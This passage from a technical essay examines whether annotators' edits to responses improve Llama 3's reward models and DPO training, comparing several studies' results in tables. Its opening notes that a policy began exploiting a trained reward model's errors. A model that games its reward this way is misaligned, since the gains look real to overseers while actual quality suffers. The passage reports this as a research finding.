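The squeezed reward improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first two passes through the prompts, training on a trained reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. This advantage later faded because the policy had begun to exploit the trained model's errors. After one pass, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. An average of variance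 and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlation mostly reflects the design, which included few reward models, two of them perfectly accurate by construction.

The reward models that were accurate on other models' answers but not on the policy's own trained the policy poorly. This supports Meta's practice of collecting new comparisons in every round, whatever loss it uses. A reward model's accuracy on a fixed public benchmark therefore can't show whether edits or margins improved it for a particular policy.

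### Training the policy directly on edits

Several groups have trained policies directly on edited text, without a reward model. Their results are relevant to Llama 3's DPO stage if Meta used edited responses there, but they don't show how edits affect the policy when they are used to train a reward model.

In direct training, an edit can help in two ways. The policy can imitate the edited answer as a target, or it can learn from the contrast to favour the edited answer over the original. For the train question, the target is the short answer with the right time, and the contrast teaches the policy to leave out the general advice.

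*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) studied a procedure close to the second editing method for Llama 3, in which the annotator gives feedback and the model revises its own response. Annotators marked passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons why. Llama 3.1 8B, which had written the responses, then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right, so a response with five disliked passages produced a chain of six versions.

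The team trained the same model on different pairs from these data. Four people compared the resulting models' answers to 40 new prompts, and a GPT-4-based judge compared answers to 138. Both sets of results are Elo ratings:

| Training data | Pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, GPT-4 judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | none | 1383 | 1355 |
| Full rewrites, as targets only | none | 1377 | 1353 |
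| Ordinary comparisons of two responses | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original and first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and full rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Neighbouring versions, reduced sample | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Neighbouring versions, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

On the usual Elo scale, the model trained on full rewrites would win about 70% of the time against the one trained on ordinary comparisons. Adding all the intermediate versions gains only 22 points, a 53% win rate against full rewrites alone, and the difference isn't statistically significant. The human ratings come from just 263 comparisons, and the 95% interval for the gap between ordinary comparisons and the best method runs from 4 to 247 points.

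The test didn't completely isolate the effect of the pairs, because the models trained on edits started from a version already fine-tuned on the full rewrites and used a different loss from the model trained on ordinary comparisons. The fine-tuning made no difference by itself, so it probably explains little of the result.

Marking the passages took little extra time. Annotators spent 455 seconds on a pair of responses when they marked passages and 419 seconds when they only chose the better response. The responses were long and the questions deliberately hard, so even choosing took a lot of reading. Rewriting a response by hand would presumably take longer than marking it.

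### A better target or a useful contrast?

In CH-Wang and colleagues' experiment, the edits worked only as a contrast. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that DPO depends mainly on the quality of the response it teaches the policy to favour. They derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss:

policy ∝ (share among chosen responses / share among rejected responses)^(1/β) × reference policy

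where both shares refer to how often a given response appears in the data for that prompt. Applied to a three-way ranking, the formula treats the middle response neutrally. It wins against the rejected response and loses to the edited one, so its two shares are equal, and only the edited response gains probability relative to it. But the derivation assumes that developers draw the two responses in each pair independently, and an annotator makes an edit from the very response it is paired with.

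Pan and colleagues tested the idea with an existing reward model as the measure of quality. They built pairs from responses of different quality, trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO, and tested it on AlpacaEval 2 with a correction for length:

| Change to the data | Held fixed | Score before | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better chosen responses | Wide gap between the two responses | 24.3 | 33.0 |
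| Better chosen responses | Narrow gap | 21.3 | 28.4 |
| Wider gap | The same good chosen responses | 31.6 | 33.0 |
| Wider gap | The same, slightly weaker chosen responses | 28.4 | 29.2 |

Raising the chosen response's reward score by one point improved the result by 2.3 to 4.0 points, while widening the gap between the chosen and rejected responses by one point improved it by 0.3 to 0.9. In another experiment, the team kept the best responses as the chosen ones and had the policy generate the rejected ones during training. This scored 37.6, compared with 35.8 for ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone.

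If this holds for edits, a developer using DPO would gain most by making the edited response the chosen one in each pair, and the choice of rejected response would matter less. But the experiments contain no human edits, and Pan and colleagues point out that DPO has nothing to learn from a pair whose chosen and rejected responses are nearly the same.

Translation provides an older test with human edits. For *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024), the team used machine translations that people had corrected, about 7,000 into German and 9,290 into Russian. They trained a multilingual model on the corrections as targets, as contrasts or as both. An automatic metric rated the results out of 100:

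| Translations or training method | German | Russian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncorrected machine translations | 94.47 | 91.35 |
| Human corrections | 97.01 | 93.78 |
| Model before training | 94.75 | 65.07 |
| Corrections as targets | 97.01 | 93.55 |
| Corrections as contrasts | 97.18 | 72.90 |
| Targets first, then contrast and targets together | 97.57 | 94.76 |

In the Russian results, the model often translated the instructions instead of the text before training, and learning to favour one translation over another did little to correct this. Once the model had learned from the targets, adding the contrast between translations raised its score by a further 1.2 points.

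Training on targets alone also made the uncorrected translations more likely, because the corrected ones resemble them. For Russian, the model gave the corrected version a higher probability than the uncorrected one in 59.5% of test sentences before training and 57.2% after training on targets alone, a change within the margin of error. With both methods, the share rose to 68.4%.

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, compared the two uses on summaries and emails, and added a third. Writing assistants collect edits as a by-product, when users fix a draft before sending it. Developers can imitate the edited text, train on the preference for it over the draft, or treat the amount of editing as a cost and learn to predict it. In the experiments, a language model played the users. A thorough user corrected a draft according to all of a hidden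 list of wishes, and a partial user according to only some of them. The table gives the amount of editing that a thorough user still had to do after training, relative to the length of the draft, so lower is better:

| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
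| Targets | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO and targets together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Imitation worked much better for summaries when the edits were thorough. This fits the team's theory that a partial edit is a poor example to imitate but still useful as a preference, because it shows which way to improve the response. Meta doesn't report telling Llama 3's annotators to make the edited response perfect, so some of their edits may resemble the partial ones. Combining imitation with preference training gave by far the best summaries, but not the best emails. Meta's version of DPO also combines the two, by adding a term with a weight of 0.2 that raises the probability of the chosen response.

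The third use is the closest to a reward model. Misra and colleagues analysed it mathematically and expect it to need the least data when the size of an edit is simple to predict, but they didn't run it. It would differ from Meta's reward model, which learns from rankings and isn't given edit sizes.

These studies disagree on whether targets or contrasts matter more, perhaps partly because their edited text came from different sources. Human translators and Misra's simulated users supplied words or preferences that the policy lacked. In CH-Wang and colleagues' experiment, the policy rewrote its own responses, so imitating the rewrites may have taught it little new, and there were only 277 of them. Llama 3's edits include both outside contributions and the model's own rewrites, in unknown proportions.

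### Why DPO can fail on light edits

In DPO, a response's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If two responses begin with the same words, the terms for those words cancel. The edited and chosen responses to the train question both begin with "You will arrive at 15:45", so those words drop out of the loss and the policy learns only from the text after them.

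Text that the original and edited responses share after the first change doesn't cancel in the DPO loss. Suppose a long itinerary gives the arrival time as 15:54 in its first line, and the annotator corrects only that. DPO then raises the probability of the remaining text when it follows the right time and lowers it when it follows the wrong one. The two contexts are almost identical to the network, so lowering the probability in the original itinerary can also lower it in the corrected one.

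The DPO loss doesn't prevent the better response from becoming less likely, because it depends only on the difference between the two responses. If the log-probability of the better response falls by 2 and that of the worse one by 12, then with β = 0.1 the scaled gap rises from 0 to 1 and the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.313, even though the better response has become about seven times less likely. CH-Wang and colleagues cite several reports of DPO failing badly on very similar pairs, a problem known as likelihood displacement. In their own experiments, DPO on neighbouring versions could make the model degenerate completely. For edits they used APO-down, one of a family of losses that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed with revised responses in mind. CH-Wang and colleagues also warn that an intermediate version may be worse than the one before it, since a half-revised text can be inconsistent.

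Misra and colleagues found that their DPO models, and those trained with both methods, tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, so they cut off the repetitions before measuring. Meta had a similar problem with Llama 3 but doesn't connect it to edits. The special tokens that mark the end of a message appear in both the chosen and rejected responses, and training on them could lead the policy to repeat itself or stop abruptly. Meta suspected that DPO was making the same tokens both more and less likely, so it excluded them from the loss. It also added a term to the loss that keeps the probability of the chosen response from falling.

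Another approach treats each word separately. In *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023) aligned machine-written medical notes with the versions that doctors and scribes had corrected. If "patient takes one aspirin daily" becomes "patient doesn't want to take aspirin", the alignment marks "takes", "one" and "daily" as removed and "patient" and "aspirin" as kept. Training lowers the probability of the removed words and raises that of the kept and added ones. They report that this worked better than DPO on edited summaries. DPO treats the whole original response as rejected, including the words the editor kept.

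A reward model doesn't have this problem, because its loss changes scores and not the probability of writing a word. Light edits are difficult for it because pairs with similar hidden states give a weak gradient.

### What an edit can change through the reward model

In rejection sampling, the reward model selects the training target from answers the policy generated, so an annotator's edited response never becomes a target itself. The edit can only change which of the policy's answers is selected.

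Suppose most of the policy's answers to the train question give the right time but add general advice about delays. A reward model trained only on the original comparison may favour those answers, while one that has also learned from the edit would pick an answer without the advice. That requires at least one such answer among the candidates:

| Share of the policy's answers without the advice | Chance of at least one in 10 | Chance of at least one in 30 |
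| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 18% | 45% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% |

If the policy never leaves out the advice, the edit has no effect on this prompt through rejection sampling. If it sometimes does, the reward model can select those answers, fine-tuning makes them more common, and the next round's samples include more of them. Over six rounds, even a rare improvement could spread. CH-Wang and colleagues compare ordinary preference training to Darwinian selection, in which a useful trait must appear before it can be selected, and training on rewritten responses to Lamarckian evolution, in which individuals pass on traits they have acquired.

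Pan and colleagues' results suggest that DPO on edited responses and using a reward model to pick better answers for fine-tuning both matter because they give the policy better answers to learn from. DPO on edited responses can also teach the policy something it has never generated, so it can benefit more from an unusually good edit.

The closest test of the indirect route comes from Chakrabarty and colleagues' work on writing quality, in which reward models trained on edits often ranked machine-written texts the same way experienced writers did. Nobody appears to have published the experiment needed to find out whether the edits improve a policy. Researchers would have to train two reward models on the same comparisons, one with the edited responses and one without, use each to select from the same candidates, and fine-tune a separate policy on each set of selections.
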